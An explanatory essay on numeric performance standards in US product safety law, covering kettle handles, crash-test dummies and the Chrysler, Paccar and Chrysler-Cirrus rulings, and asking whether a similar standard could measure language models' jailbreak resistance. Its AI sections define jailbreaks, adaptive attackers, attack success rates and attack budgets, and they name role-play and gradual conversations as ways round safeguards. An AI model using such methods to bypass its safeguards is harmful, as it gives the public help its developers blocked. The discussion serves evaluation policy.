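# Numeric performance standards in product safety law, and whether one could be written for jailbreak resistance

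## The parts of a numeric safety standard

A numeric performance standard legally requires a product to meet a stated value for a measured or calculated quantity, but lets the maker choose the design. Such standards cover cars, medical tests, aircraft, toys and mining machinery, and people usually quote them as a single figure. That figure is of little use until the law also specifies how to measure the quantity, under what conditions, and how the readings determine whether a product passes.

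Three legal regimes show how this works. In US vehicle law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2016) limits the forces and accelerations measured on dummies in test crashes. In US medical device law, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 866.3328* requires a rapid influenza test to agree with an accepted reference test on at least 80 percent of positive specimens. In aviation, regulators ask manufacturers to show by calculation that a system failure that could destroy the aircraft will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

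Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face people who search for wordings that get a model to give help its developer tried to block, such as instructions for a weapon. A wording that works is called a jailbreak. Car crash tests don't have this problem, because a crash barrier doesn't adapt to the car that hits it. The open question is whether a legislature or regulator could write an enforceable numeric standard for jailbreak resistance and, if not, which features of the older standards are missing.

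### Performance, design and process requirements

Suppose a government wants fewer people to burn their hands on electric kettles. A design standard would require makers to use a particular plastic, 8 mm thick, for every handle. A performance standard would require the handle to stay at or below 55 °C and let the maker choose the material. A process requirement would make each maker study how customers get burned, write a plan to prevent it and revise the plan every year. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* describes this last approach as directing organisations to plan towards a public goal while leaving them free to choose how to reach it.

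The government could also forbid kettles that hurt people and punish makers after an injury. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classes such a rule as a general duty, and gives as an example the US requirement that employers keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. An author at the Mercatus Center recalls a saying at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." A general duty does require a result, as a performance standard does, but that result is preventing the harm itself rather than controlling one of the steps that lead to it.

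Performance standards vary a good deal in precision. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a summary of a workshop of regulators and scholars, contrasts two rules for vegetation beside a railway. One requires that vegetation not become a fire hazard or block the view; the other requires that it stay at least three feet from the track. The second rule is far easier to enforce but less directly tied to safety, since a dry bush four feet from the track can still burn.

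The line between performance and design standards is blurry too. Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, points out that if makers know only one way to meet a limit, the limit gives them no more freedom than an order to build the product that way. Regulators also combine the two types. US rail rules, for example, require passenger cars to have sections that absorb crash energy, and set how much energy those sections must absorb.

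US policy has favoured performance standards for decades. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* traces the preference to presidential orders from the early 1990s on, which tell agencies to specify objectives wherever feasible. The reasoning is that firms will find the cheapest way to meet an objective. There is little evidence for this. Coglianese and Nash searched for systematic studies comparing performance standards with the alternatives and found none, and Coglianese was still reporting a shortage in 2019.

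Some scholars prefer process requirements for AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI products are too varied and change too fast for uniform performance tests. They make an exception for narrow uses, such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can take the same test as any other brake. Jailbreak resistance falls between these cases, because the model is general-purpose but a rule could cover a single kind of failure, such as help with a biological weapon. Their objection therefore does not settle whether jailbreak resistance could have a numeric standard.

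### The eight parts, with a kettle

An enforceable number has eight parts. In an invented rule on kettle handles they might look like this.

| Part | What it fixes | In the kettle rule |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What the tester measures or calculates | The highest temperature on the part of the handle that a hand grips |
| Limit | The value the product must meet | No more than 55 °C |
| Test procedure | The steps and instruments | Fix a thermocouple (a wire temperature probe) to the grip, boil the kettle once, take the highest reading over the next ten minutes |
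| Test conditions | Everything held fixed during the test | Kettle full, water at 15 °C, lid shut, room at 23 °C |
| Tolerances | The permitted deviation of a condition or instrument | Room within 2 °C of the stated value, probe accurate to 1 °C |
| Decision rule | How results become pass or fail | Buy ten kettles; all ten must pass |
| Responsible party | Who must comply | The maker, or the importer of a foreign kettle |
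| Consequence of failure | What happens next | The company stops sales, recalls the kettles and pays a fine |

Take a kettle whose handle peaks at 53 °C in this test. It passes. Now leave the limit alone and alter the other parts.

A numeric safety standard must first define the quantity to be measured, including where on the product to measure it. If a tester averages the temperature over a whole handle, the average can hide a scorching patch near the body. For electrically operated toys, *§ 1505.6 Performance* in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) separates the part of a handle that a child grasps from the part within seven-sixteenths of an inch of the surface it is fixed to. *§ 1505.7 Maximum acceptable surface temperatures* sets a limit of 60 °C for a plastic grip and 75 °C for the plastic next to the joint, so the limit for a hot spot can change by 15 °C if it moves a few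 millimetres.

The same table limits a metal grip to 50 °C and a glass one to 55 °C, because metal passes heat into skin faster. The limits also depend on assumptions about people. ASTM (2020), a standards organisation, derives acceptable surface temperatures from the likely contact time and the level of injury chosen as acceptable. It uses five seconds of contact for industrial settings and mentions a proposal to use sixty for consumer products, because children and the elderly react more slowly. It recommends allowing no injury worse than a first-degree burn on the average subject.

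The standard must also specify when to measure the temperature, because heat takes time to move through plastic. Suppose a kettle's handle is at 44 °C when the water boils and peaks at 53 °C six minutes later. A tester who stops at the boil records 44 °C, and would also pass a kettle whose handle warms with the same delay but peaks at 62 °C. The kettle rule can't simply borrow the toy rule's procedure, which generally treats a temperature as constant once three readings, taken fifteen minutes apart, show no change. That procedure suits a toy left running for hours, but a kettle that switches itself off after four minutes will have cooled down by the time the readings are finished.

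Of the test conditions, room temperature distorts the result most. The handle runs 30 degrees above room temperature, so it measures 51 °C in a room at 21 °C and 60 °C in a room at 30 °C. The toy rule permits any room temperature between those two, so a laboratory can lower the reading by nine degrees by testing at the cool end. One remedy is to limit the rise over room temperature instead. iTeh Standards' *EN IEC 60335-1:2023/A11:2023* (2023), a summary of a European appliance standard, lists such limits for appliances that appeal to children, from a rise of 38 degrees for bare metal to 58 for thicker plastic. The result then hardly depends on the laboratory's choice of room temperature, although the handle will still get hotter in a warmer kitchen.

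Within the tolerances, the government's laboratory may run its room two degrees warm, and its probe may read one degree high. A handle that truly peaks at 52 °C can then measure 55 °C, and the 53 °C kettle can fail. A careful maker therefore designs for 52 °C or less. This three-degree gap below the limit is a compliance margin, which a maker keeps so that ordinary variation does not cause a failure.

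Kettles of the same model also differ from one another, so whether the model passes depends on how many are tested and how the results are combined. Suppose handle temperatures follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) around 53 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, and ignore measurement error. About 9 percent of kettles then exceed 55 °C. If the rule calls for a test of one kettle, the model passes about 91 times in 100. If ten kettles must all pass, the chance is 0.91 to the tenth power, or a little under 40 percent. If only the average of ten must stay within 55 °C, the model passes practically every time. The influenza rule addresses this problem by setting a floor for the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval, in addition to the 80 percent threshold, so that a maker cannot pass because a few specimens happened to do well.

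Without a responsible party, the maker can blame the importer and the importer the shop. Without a consequence, the number is advice.

Some limits leave out parts of the standard. A US rule for mining equipment, the eCFR's *§ 18.23 Limitation of external surface temperatures*, is a single sentence limiting external surfaces to 150 °C "under normal operating conditions". It includes no test procedure and doesn't define "normal". For engines in mines, the Code of Federal Regulations' *30 CFR 36.48* sets a limit of 400 °F and lets the Mine Safety and Health Administration prescribe where to measure. That can work, but the regulator's choice of measuring points then becomes part of the limit.

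A standard can have all eight parts and still miss its purpose if the test conditions differ from the conditions of use. The test boils a kettle once, for example, but a family making tea for guests boils it three times in a row. Makers can also widen the gap on purpose. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, describe how Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to run clean in laboratory tests and then emit more than 40 times the permitted pollution on the road. Makers of heavy truck engines had done much the same in the 1990s. The limit was precise and the instruments were good, but the test did not capture what the engines emitted on the road.

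### Legal forms of a number

A legislature can write the number into a statute, and then only the legislature can change it. More often, it authorizes an agency to write binding regulations, and the agency chooses the number. The US Food and Drug Administration set the influenza requirement this way in *Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Influenza Virus Antigen Detection Test Systems* (2017), an order that moved these tests into a stricter class.

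Agencies also adopt technical standards by reference, which means that the regulation names a document by a private standards body and that document becomes law. US agencies adopt a particular edition, so a maker knows exactly which text applies, even if engineers have long since stopped using it. The toy rule, as the eCFR showed it in July 2026, still uses a table of permitted thermocouple errors that the American National Standards Institute approved in 1964. An old edition does little harm for thermocouples, but a list of known jailbreaks would become outdated faster.

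Guidance is the weakest form. An agency uses it to tell makers what it recommends, or what evidence it expects to find persuasive, but makers are not bound by it. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted guidance of this kind for AI, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). Guidance can become more binding in practice. Coglianese and Nash note that codes of practice, which help firms that lack the means to work out compliance themselves, sometimes end up functioning as prescriptive rules. FDA also includes a guidance document among the "special controls" (the conditions attached to a class of devices) for tests that detect new influenza A strains.

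One standard can span several documents. NHTSA's crash limits are in a regulation, while much of the detail a laboratory needs, including how to position the dummies, is in a separate NHTSA manual, *TP-208 Occupant Crash Protection*.

### Self-certification and approval before sale

Under self-certification, the maker declares that the product complies and starts selling it. The regulator later buys samples and tests them. US vehicle law works this way. The standard must be worded precisely, because the maker has to predict what a government laboratory will find months later. The law therefore requires objective tests, which give the same result under the same conditions, with the results read from instruments.

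With approval before sale, the maker submits evidence to the regulator and waits for a decision. Regulators approve influenza tests and aircraft designs this way. Because the agency can ask for more data or question an assumption, its numeric standard can leave more to judgement. The process causes delay, and the agency needs staff who understand the product as well as the applicant does.

A vague numeric limit causes more trouble under self-certification than under approval before sale. If the kettle rule omits the room temperature, an approving agency can settle the point with the applicant before the first sale. Under self-certification, the omission comes to light after a hundred thousand kettles have been sold, and the two sides argue about it in court.

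### Terms for language models

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a language model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and control who may hold an account. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, also treats the work of keeping these measures effective over time as a safeguard.

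A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards were meant to prevent. It might be a role-play story, or a long conversation that gradually approaches the forbidden subject. Every leading system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

An adaptive attacker is a person or program that studies a particular defence and changes the attack in response. Such attackers can also share the weaknesses they find. The kettle has no counterpart, since heat does not adapt to the design of the handle. The AI Security Institute advises developers to specify which attackers they are defending against and to reassess their safeguards regularly as new jailbreaks develop.

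The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the safeguards fail in a stated test. These two shares can differ. If testers try each of 100 requests ten times and get through exactly once on 50 of them, the rate is 5 percent of attempts but 50 percent of requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons between rates that do not measure the same thing.

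The attack budget is what a test allows the attacker: attempts, time, money, skill and access. It is one of the test conditions, like the full kettle and the warm room. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, treats the budget as the quantity to measure. Its hypothetical developer estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses that estimate to work out the remaining risk. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that, for some kinds of request, jailbreaking the best-protected models now takes longer and more sophisticated attacks. A test that gives the attacker an afternoon may therefore pass a model that would fail within a week.

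## What courts mean by an objective test

The requirement for objective tests comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Congress passed it in a year when a Senate committee expected more than 50,000 deaths on American roads. The Act allowed the government to set minimum performance standards for new vehicles, provided that each standard was practicable, met a real safety need and was "stated in objective terms". NHTSA's standards must still meet these conditions today.

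A House committee report explained two of these conditions. A practicable standard took account of cost and of whether the industry had the technology to meet the goal. An objective standard let people decide by measurement whether a product complied, "without recourse to any subjective determination". Under self-certification, a maker whose cars turned out not to comply faced fines at the time of up to $1,000 per car, to a maximum of $400,000, and a court could stop it selling them.

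But the Act did not define "objective" or specify whether the word applied to the test as well as the limit. In 1972 a group of carmakers put that question to the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit.

### The airbag standard and its dummy

Standard 208 began in 1967 as a requirement to install seat belts, but only around 20 to 30 percent of occupants used a lap belt, and 1 to 5 percent used a lap and shoulder belt together. In 1969 the agency therefore proposed "passive" protection, which works without any action by the occupant. The version that reached the court would have required it in every seat by August 1975, in frontal, angled and side crashes and in rollovers. The text did not name airbags, but automakers argued that nothing else could meet the requirement, and the court found no evidence to the contrary.

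A car would pass or fail based on measurements from instruments inside a dummy. The dummy's chest deceleration could not exceed 60 g, except for very brief peaks. A "severity index" for the head, calculated from the size and duration of its decelerations, could not exceed 1,000, and the load on the upper leg could not exceed 1,400 pounds.

Chrysler, Jeep, American Motors, Ford and an association of importers challenged the standard under all three conditions of the Act. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, Peck (1972), writing for the court, rejected their first two arguments. The court held that airbags did not have to be ready for every car, because Congress wanted the agency to push manufacturers to develop new technology. It also held that the effectiveness of seat belts did not invalidate the standard. Although a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accidents had found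 no deaths below 60 mph among people wearing both belts, the agency was entitled to give weight to how few Americans wore them.

The third argument concerned the dummy, and it succeeded. Standard 208 called for a dummy built to Recommended Practice J963, a document from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) that described the dummy's size, shape, mass and movement in general terms. The court found three defects in it:

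- J963 allowed the neck to be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, which changed the forces on the head.
- Its procedure for checking how far the chest gives under load was so loose that two dummies could both satisfy J963 and record very different peak decelerations.
- It required a head "geometrically similar to the human head", with a cavity for instruments and a pliable covering. As Peck pointed out, it did not fix the covering's thickness or its behaviour on impact, although both can alter what the instruments record.

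SAE had never meant J963 to be used this way. Its dummy subcommittee recorded in May 1971 that the document described a research tool and could serve only as a guide. The government's own Safety Systems Laboratory thought it was not definitive enough. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, had warned the agency that anyone who wanted a dummy built to J963 would have to hire an engineer to finish designing it. The agency did not really dispute these criticisms, but defended J963 as the most complete specification available.

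### The court's argument

Under Peck's definition, an objective test must be able to give identical results when its conditions are exactly duplicated. Its result must be "decisively demonstrable by performing a rational test procedure". Compliance must depend on readings from measuring instruments rather than on people's opinions. Peck took this definition from the Center for Auto Safety's comments on an early draft of the standard, though by the time of the case the Center was warning the court against striking the standard down.

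The last part is less strict than it sounds. In the rollover test, an observer checked whether any part of a dummy left the car. Peck accepted this as objective because nobody could reasonably disagree about what had happened. The second part had little bearing on the case, and he did not explain what would make a procedure irrational.

The reasoning that led from the definition to the result can be set out in six steps:

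1. The Act requires standards in objective terms so that measurement can settle whether a vehicle complies.
2. The maker certifies the vehicle and pays the penalty if the agency later finds that it fails, so the maker must be able to predict the agency's result from its own.
3. No maker can do that unless the test procedure and the instruments are objective, as well as the limit.
4. Under Standard 208, the dummy is the instrument.
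5. Two dummies can both satisfy J963 and give substantially different readings in the same crash.
6. A maker's own result therefore does not tell it what the agency will find, and the dummy requirement is not objective.

Suppose the limit is 60 g. A maker crashes a car with a soft-chested dummy and records 55 g, and the agency crashes an identical car with a stiff-chested dummy and records 64 g. The car passes the maker's test and fails the agency's, even though both dummies satisfy J963, both sets of instruments are accurate and the limit is clear.

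The agency had largely conceded the fifth step. The third step is the one open to real argument, because the Act applies the word "objective" to standards and never to tests.

### The agency's two replies

The agency first replied that it was sponsoring research on dummies and intended to amend the standard with better specifications when the results came in. Peck thought this obviously inadequate. A maker designs a restraint by building one, crashing it, reading the dummy's measurements and changing the design. The agency cannot sensibly require a maker to do that work by a fixed deadline when nobody knows what the final dummy will be. Peck held that the agency could require makers to invent a new safety device, but could not require them to invent the device for measuring its performance at the same time.

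The second reply was a promise not to punish makers for differences between dummies. At a meeting in July 1971, Ford's lawyer asked what would happen if Ford's test showed a pass and the agency's showed a failure because the dummies were slightly different. The agency answered the next month in a letter from Hartman (1971), in *FMVSS Interpretation*. He agreed that this might well happen, because crash tests with dummies involved so many physical variables that it was "difficult if not impossible" to specify every relevant condition and eliminate every permissible variation. The agency would then hold an inquiry. If it concluded that the dummies entirely explained the difference, and that the maker's own test conformed fully to the standard, it would not treat the failure in its own test as a basis for finding noncompliance.

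That October the agency published much the same promise in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Peck called it "illusory". Before a maker could benefit, the agency would have to make up to three judgements, including the decisive one about whether the dummies had caused the difference. In the example above, someone would have to work out how much of the 9 g gap came from the dummies and how much from the two cars or the way the two laboratories ran the crash. The standard provided no method for doing this, so the promise brought back an official's opinion where Congress had wanted a measurement.

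Hartman's concession still describes crash testing reasonably well, and it would be a serious problem for any standard if the law required every conceivable variable to be fixed. But Peck objected only to particular gaps that the agency had the power to close. The agency had itself observed that only the regulated product needed to be described in terms of performance. A dummy was a measuring instrument, so the agency could lawfully fix its design with detailed drawings. That remedy would be harder to apply to the human attacker in a jailbreak test.

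The court struck down the paragraph requiring the J963 dummy. It told the agency to write any new specification in objective terms that would "assure comparable results among testing agencies", and to delay the passive restraint requirement until a reasonable time after the agency had done so.

### The separate opinion

Judge William Miller agreed with most of this but would have upheld the standard. He read the Act as distinguishing safety standards from methods of testing for compliance. One section authorised the government to cooperate with industry in developing both and listed them separately, while the sections that required objective terms mentioned only standards. He therefore considered the 60 g limit to be the standard and the dummy a means of checking it, so only the limit had to be objective. In his view, "objective" meant only measurable, and the 60 g limit met that requirement.

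Miller also disagreed with the majority that a finished dummy had to come first. He thought nobody had built a sufficiently refined dummy because nobody had needed one before the airbag. He expected the two technologies to improve together, and he thought industry could be made to help with both. Waiting for the dummy would, in his view, indefinitely delay a device that promised to save lives.

The text of the Act supports his reading, or at least does not contradict it. His reading deals less well with the manufacturer's problem, because a chest limit of 60 g has no settled meaning until someone specifies which dummy to use, and under J963 the result could vary from one dummy to the next. Miller partly accepted this, since he thought the agency had to publish complete specifications for its test instrument within a reasonable time before the standard took effect. He therefore disagreed with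 the majority largely about timing. He would have let the agency impose the legal obligation first and finish the instrument later, and trusted it to leave enough time between the two.

The Center for Auto Safety made a similar objection. It said that if a flaw in the test procedure could bring down a safety standard, the tail would "wag the dog". Peck replied that the dog was the performance standard, which included both the injury limits and the test procedures, and the tail was the hardware, which each maker could choose for itself. Without a reliable test, the agency would in effect be ordering makers to fit airbags while giving them no dependable way to show that an airbag, or some alternative to it, was good enough.

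### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Three terms that engineers use for the quality of a test help explain the problem with the J963 dummy. A test is repeatable if the same laboratory, using the same equipment, gets nearly the same result each time. It is reproducible if different laboratories, each with its own equipment, get nearly the same result. It is valid if the result predicts the real outcome that the test is meant to represent, which here is injury to a living person.

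Suppose the two laboratories each crash three identical cars. The one with the soft-chested dummy records 55, 56 and 55 g, and the one with the stiff-chested dummy records 64, 63 and 64 g. Each laboratory's test is repeatable, but the results are not reproducible, because they differ between laboratories. J963 seems to have had roughly this problem. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory had tentatively concluded that existing dummies could achieve "a degree of repeatability", but it called for a fuller specification of how they should behave. The defects in the neck, chest and head all concerned differences between dummies.

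Peck's definition requires identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated, which sounds mostly like repeatability. His order to the agency requires comparable results among testing agencies, which is plainly reproducibility. The order is less strict in one respect, since comparable results need not be identical, but its requirement is more useful because self-certification depends on two organisations getting the same answer.

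The makers also challenged the dummy's validity, arguing that it was a poor predictor of how a human body responds. Peck had already found the dummy inadequate, so he saw no need to rule on this. A test can therefore be objective and still predict injuries poorly. A dummy cast from solid steel to exact drawings might give consistent readings in every laboratory but predict broken ribs poorly. A maker with that complaint would probably do better to invoke the requirement that a standard meet the need for safety.

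### Ford's challenge and the new dummy

The same three judges soon had to decide how much of Standard 208 remained in force. In February 1972 the agency had given makers a temporary alternative to passive restraints. They could install seat belts with an ignition interlock, which stops the engine from starting until the people in the front seats have buckled up. The belts for the driver and the right front passenger also had to keep the dummy's readings within the injury limits. Ford had asked for the interlock option and did not object to it, but it objected to testing the belts with the dummy.

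Both sides accepted that the 1972 decision had ruled out the dummy test. Ford wanted the whole amendment sent back to the agency, since it now contained no method of testing the front belts. The agency answered that those belts only had to meet Standard 209, an older standard that covered everything from the strength of the webbing to its resistance to micro-organisms. Peck (1973), in *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, sided with the agency and denied Ford's petition, so the interlock requirement stood.

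The decision also established, at least for the Sixth Circuit, that a limit is invalid if the instrument used to measure it is invalid. The injury criteria were readings taken from the dummy, so once the dummy was invalid, Peck reasoned, the criteria "can also be said to be invalid". The 60 g limit therefore no longer bound anyone, although nobody had found anything wrong with the number itself.

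The agency responded to the 1972 ruling much as the court had suggested. In 1973 it added Part 572 to the Code of Federal Regulations for crash dummy specifications. The first entry was the Hybrid II, which represented a man of average size and which the agency specified in far more detail than J963 had. The injury limits are in a different part of the Code, so the regulations now separate them from the dummy specifications, as Miller wanted, although both are binding.

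*The Process of Evalution and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, a later paper by NHTSA staff Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, describes how a dummy gets into Part 572. The agency first buys several examples, from every manufacturer if there is more than one. It takes them apart and checks each piece against the engineering drawings, which must be free of patent and trade-secret claims so that anybody can use them. If two manufacturers make a part differently and cannot agree on a compromise, NHTSA picks a design.

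The agency then strikes or bends the parts that matter most in a crash, such as by dropping the head or hitting the chest with a probe, and sets a range within which the response must fall. For one advanced lower leg, it tested samples from several manufacturers three times each and allowed responses within 10 percent of the average. Laboratories typically run such checks just before and just after a crash test to show whether the dummy was working properly during the test. These checks directly address J963's loose specifications for the neck and chest. Results still vary in actual crash tests, but a manufacturer can at least find out whether its dummy responds within the same limits as the government's.

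Rhule and colleagues read the first part of Peck's definition as covering both repeatability and reproducibility, and NHTSA tests candidate dummies for both. It also tests them for biofidelity, meaning how closely a dummy's response matches a human body's. Biofidelity is part of the validity question that the court did not address.

### Road surfaces and seat belt anchorages

Later courts kept the 1972 definition but addressed some of the concerns it covered through other legal requirements. A 1978 Ninth Circuit case concerned Standard 121, which required trucks with air brakes to stop within a set distance. The standard specified the friction of the test surface by "skid number", with 75 representing a dry road and 30 a wet one. Truck makers complained that a test track's friction changes with time and use, so a truck could pass on their track and fail on the government's.

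Ely (1978), in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, held that the test was still objective. Two tracks with the same skid number would give the same result, and 75 was a definite value even though it was difficult to maintain a surface at 75. But the test was not practicable. Nobody could hold the skid number steady, so makers could protect themselves only by leaving a large compliance margin and testing on surfaces much slicker than the rule required.

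NHTSA replied that it already allowed for this by running its own tests on a stickier surface, with a skid number of 85. Ely was no more impressed by that than Peck had been by the promise about dummies. Makers were entitled to test criteria on which they could rely "with certainty", and informal assurances were not enough. The same went for several things the standard left out, such as the time between tests and how long a wheel could lock. (The court also threw out the stopping distances from 60 mph, but mainly because the antilock devices needed to achieve them kept failing on the road.)

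*Paccar* distinguishes between failing to specify a test condition, as J963 did with the neck, and specifying one that is hard to maintain, as Standard 121 did with friction. After 1978, a manufacturer facing the second fault had a better argument that the standard was not "practicable" than that it was not "objective".

The first fault recurred in the 1990s with Standard 210, which covers the anchorages that hold seat belts to the car. The tester fastens the belt around a metal block shaped like a pelvis, pulls with a force that rises to 3,000 pounds within 30 seconds, and holds that force for ten seconds. The standard did not specify where on the seat the block should start. Chrysler put it against the seat back, and its 1995 Cirrus and Stratus models passed. NHTSA's contractor put it several inches further forward, and a rear anchorage on a Cirrus gave way at 2,829 pounds.

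Chrysler told NHTSA that an unspecified test procedure could not support a finding of noncompliance. Weinstein (1995) answered for the agency in *Compliance of MY 1995 Cirrus/Stratus with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard* that the 1972 decision prohibited only tests based on subjective determinations. He said this test met all three parts of the definition: Chrysler had repeated it and got the same failure, the forward position was rational because it matched the way a belt lies around a small woman, and the result came from a measured force. He added that when a standard leaves a condition open, the agency presumes that a vehicle must pass under every version of that condition.

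Weinstein had a good case on the definition, but the agency lost on other grounds. Edwards (1998), in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation*, reversed an order to recall about 91,000 cars because NHTSA had not given Chrysler fair notice of what the standard required. The duty to give fair notice comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process as well as from the Act. A maker acting in good faith must be able to identify the agency's requirements with "ascertainable certainty". NHTSA's own diagram of the test showed the block against the seat back, and the agency had at least once tested a car that way. Edwards wrote that Chrysler would have needed "extraordinary intuition" to guess the right position.

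The ruling left NHTSA free to test across a range of positions, but required it to write the range into Standard 210 or refer there to another standard that contained it. NHTSA took nearly 26 years to do this. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024) set out three-dimensional zones in which the blocks must sit before the full pull begins, and gave makers the option of using a new test device shaped roughly like a human torso and pelvis. Most makers have until September 2027 to comply.

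## Crash-test limits, conditions and tolerances

Standard 208 now specifies most of what the Sixth Circuit found imprecise in 1972, in enough detail to include the weight of the dummy's shoes. An ordinary new car must meet NHTSA's injury limits in frontal crashes into a fixed, rigid barrier, with a dummy in each of the driver's and front passenger's seats. The dummies are Hybrid IIIs, the successors to the Hybrid II, and the tests use two sizes. One represents a man of average build and the other a woman at the 5th percentile, who is smaller than about 95 percent of women.

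| Dummies | Seat belts | Speed | Angle of the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average man | Fastened | Any speed up to 56 km/h (35 mph) | Square to the car's path |
| Average man | Unfastened | Any speed from 32 to 40 km/h (20 to 25 mph) | Up to 30 degrees either way |
| Small woman | Fastened | Any speed up to 56 km/h | Square, within 5 degrees |
| Small woman | Unfastened | Any speed from 32 to 40 km/h | Square, within 5 degrees |

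Another crash test uses a crushable barrier that overlaps only part of the car's front. Separate tests check that the airbag will not badly injure a child or a small driver sitting too close to it.

### The test, step by step

With practical details filled in from NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 208, Occupant Crash Protection* (2005), the manual for the private laboratories that test cars for the government, a test with the average-sized male dummy runs roughly like this:

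1. Technicians load the car to its rated luggage capacity and fill the fuel tank to between 92 and 94 percent with Stoddard solvent, which is harder to ignite than petrol.
2. They set each front seat midway between its front and rear positions, at its lowest height. (For the small woman, they move it as far forward as it will go.)
3. They check that the dummies respond within the ranges in Part 572, dress them in cotton shirts, short trousers and shoes, and tighten each joint until it barely holds the limb out straight.
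4. They keep the dummies in air at 69 to 72 °F for 16 hours, because a dummy's rubber and plastic parts stiffen in the cold.
5. They seat the dummies with the head level to within half a degree and the hip within half an inch of a reference point. They tape the driver's thumbs to the steering wheel so lightly that an upward push of two to five pounds frees the hand.
6. A cable tows the car along at least 500 feet of level track, gently enough not to shift the dummies, and lets go just before the end so that the car rolls into the barrier at a constant speed. The barrier is a block of reinforced concrete weighing about 100,000 pounds, faced with plywood.
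7. Instruments inside the dummies record accelerations and forces, and software calculates the results from the first 300 milliseconds after impact.

### The injury limits

Both dummies must stay inside the passenger compartment, and every reading must be within its limit. (A newton, the unit of force below, is about the weight of a small apple.)

| Reading | Average man | Small woman |
|---|---|---|
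| Head injury criterion | 700 | 700 |
| Neck injury index | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neck tension | 4,170 newtons | 2,620 newtons |
| Neck compression | 4,000 newtons | 2,520 newtons |
| Chest acceleration | 60 g, except for peaks totalling 3 milliseconds | The same |
| Chest compression | 63 mm | 52 mm |
| Force along each thigh | 10,000 newtons | 6,805 newtons |

The neck index combines force and bending because a neck can tolerate some pulls and bends separately but not together. It divides the force along the neck by one critical value and the bending moment by another, then adds the two fractions. For the average man, the critical values are 6,806 newtons in tension, 310 newton-metres when the head bends forward and 135 newton-metres when it bends back. A pull of 2,000 newtons with a forward bend of 100 newton-metres scores 0.29 plus 0.32, which comes to 0.62 when the fractions are added before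 rounding, and passes. If the bend is backward instead, the score is 0.29 plus 0.74, or 1.03, and the result is a fail, although the tension is less than half the separate limit for tension.

The limits reflect a choice about how much risk to accept. GAO's *Highway Safety* (1995), a review of government crash tests by the audit office of Congress, explains that the agency set the limits then in force to correspond to about a one-in-six chance of a life-threatening injury. The link between the limits and particular injuries was fairly rough. For example, researchers associated a chest acceleration of 60 g with four or more broken ribs, and three inches of chest compression, the old limit, with major tears to the spleen or kidneys.

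### The head injury criterion

The head injury criterion, or HIC, combines how sharply the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts. Three accelerometers at the head's centre of gravity give its total acceleration at each moment, in multiples of g. Software then takes every pair of times t1 and t2 that are no more than 15 milliseconds apart, and keeps the largest value of:

HIC = (t2 − t1) × [average acceleration between t1 and t2]^2.5

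Time is in seconds, and the average is the integral of the acceleration from t1 to t2, divided by t2 − t1.

If the head undergoes a constant 80 g for 10 milliseconds, HIC is 0.01 × 80^2.5, or about 572, and the car passes. At 90 g for the same 10 milliseconds, HIC is about 768, and the car fails. Increasing the acceleration by an eighth raises the score by about a third. Lengthening the 80 g pulse to 15 milliseconds raises HIC to about 859. A still longer pulse doesn't increase the score, because HIC is calculated over a window of at most 15 milliseconds.

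The length of the window is therefore as much a part of the limit as the 700. An older version of the test had a limit of 1,000 and a window of up to 36 milliseconds. A constant 60 g lasting 36 milliseconds narrowly fails the old test, with a score of about 1,004, but easily passes the new one, with about 418.

The power of 2.5 also magnifies differences between dummies. If one dummy's head registers 5 percent more acceleration than another's throughout the same crash, its HIC is about 13 percent higher. A car that scores 640 with the first dummy would score about 723 with the second. A laboratory could therefore turn a pass into a failure by being careless about neck stiffness or skull padding, the two head-and-neck defects that Peck found in the old dummy specification.

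Even two carefully specified dummies can give different results. From 1986 the agency let makers choose between the Hybrid II and the Hybrid III, with the same head limit of 1,000 for both. GAO compared driver-side head scores in the government's compliance tests from 1988 to 1993. In cars without airbags, the Hybrid II averaged 492 and the Hybrid III 667. In cars with airbags, the Hybrid II averaged 482 and the Hybrid III 268. The Hybrid III's more flexible neck may explain both differences, but the comparison can't prove that. The two dummies were tested in different cars, and each maker presumably picked the dummy it expected to suit its car.

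Makers also complained that the Hybrid III could record a high HIC when its head had hit nothing. They considered such a score meaningless because researchers had developed the criterion to predict skull fractures. But the agency thought the Hybrid III more humanlike overall, and required it in all Standard 208 compliance tests from September 1997, partly so that results from different makers would be comparable.

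### Ranges in the regulation and tolerances in the manual

Where Standard 208 specifies a range, the car must meet the requirements "at all values within the range", so it must pass with the dummies at 69 °F and at 72 °F. In the dispute over the Chrysler seat belt anchorages, the agency had presumed something similar about a condition that the standard at issue left open. In Standard 208 the rule is explicit, so a maker can plan for it.

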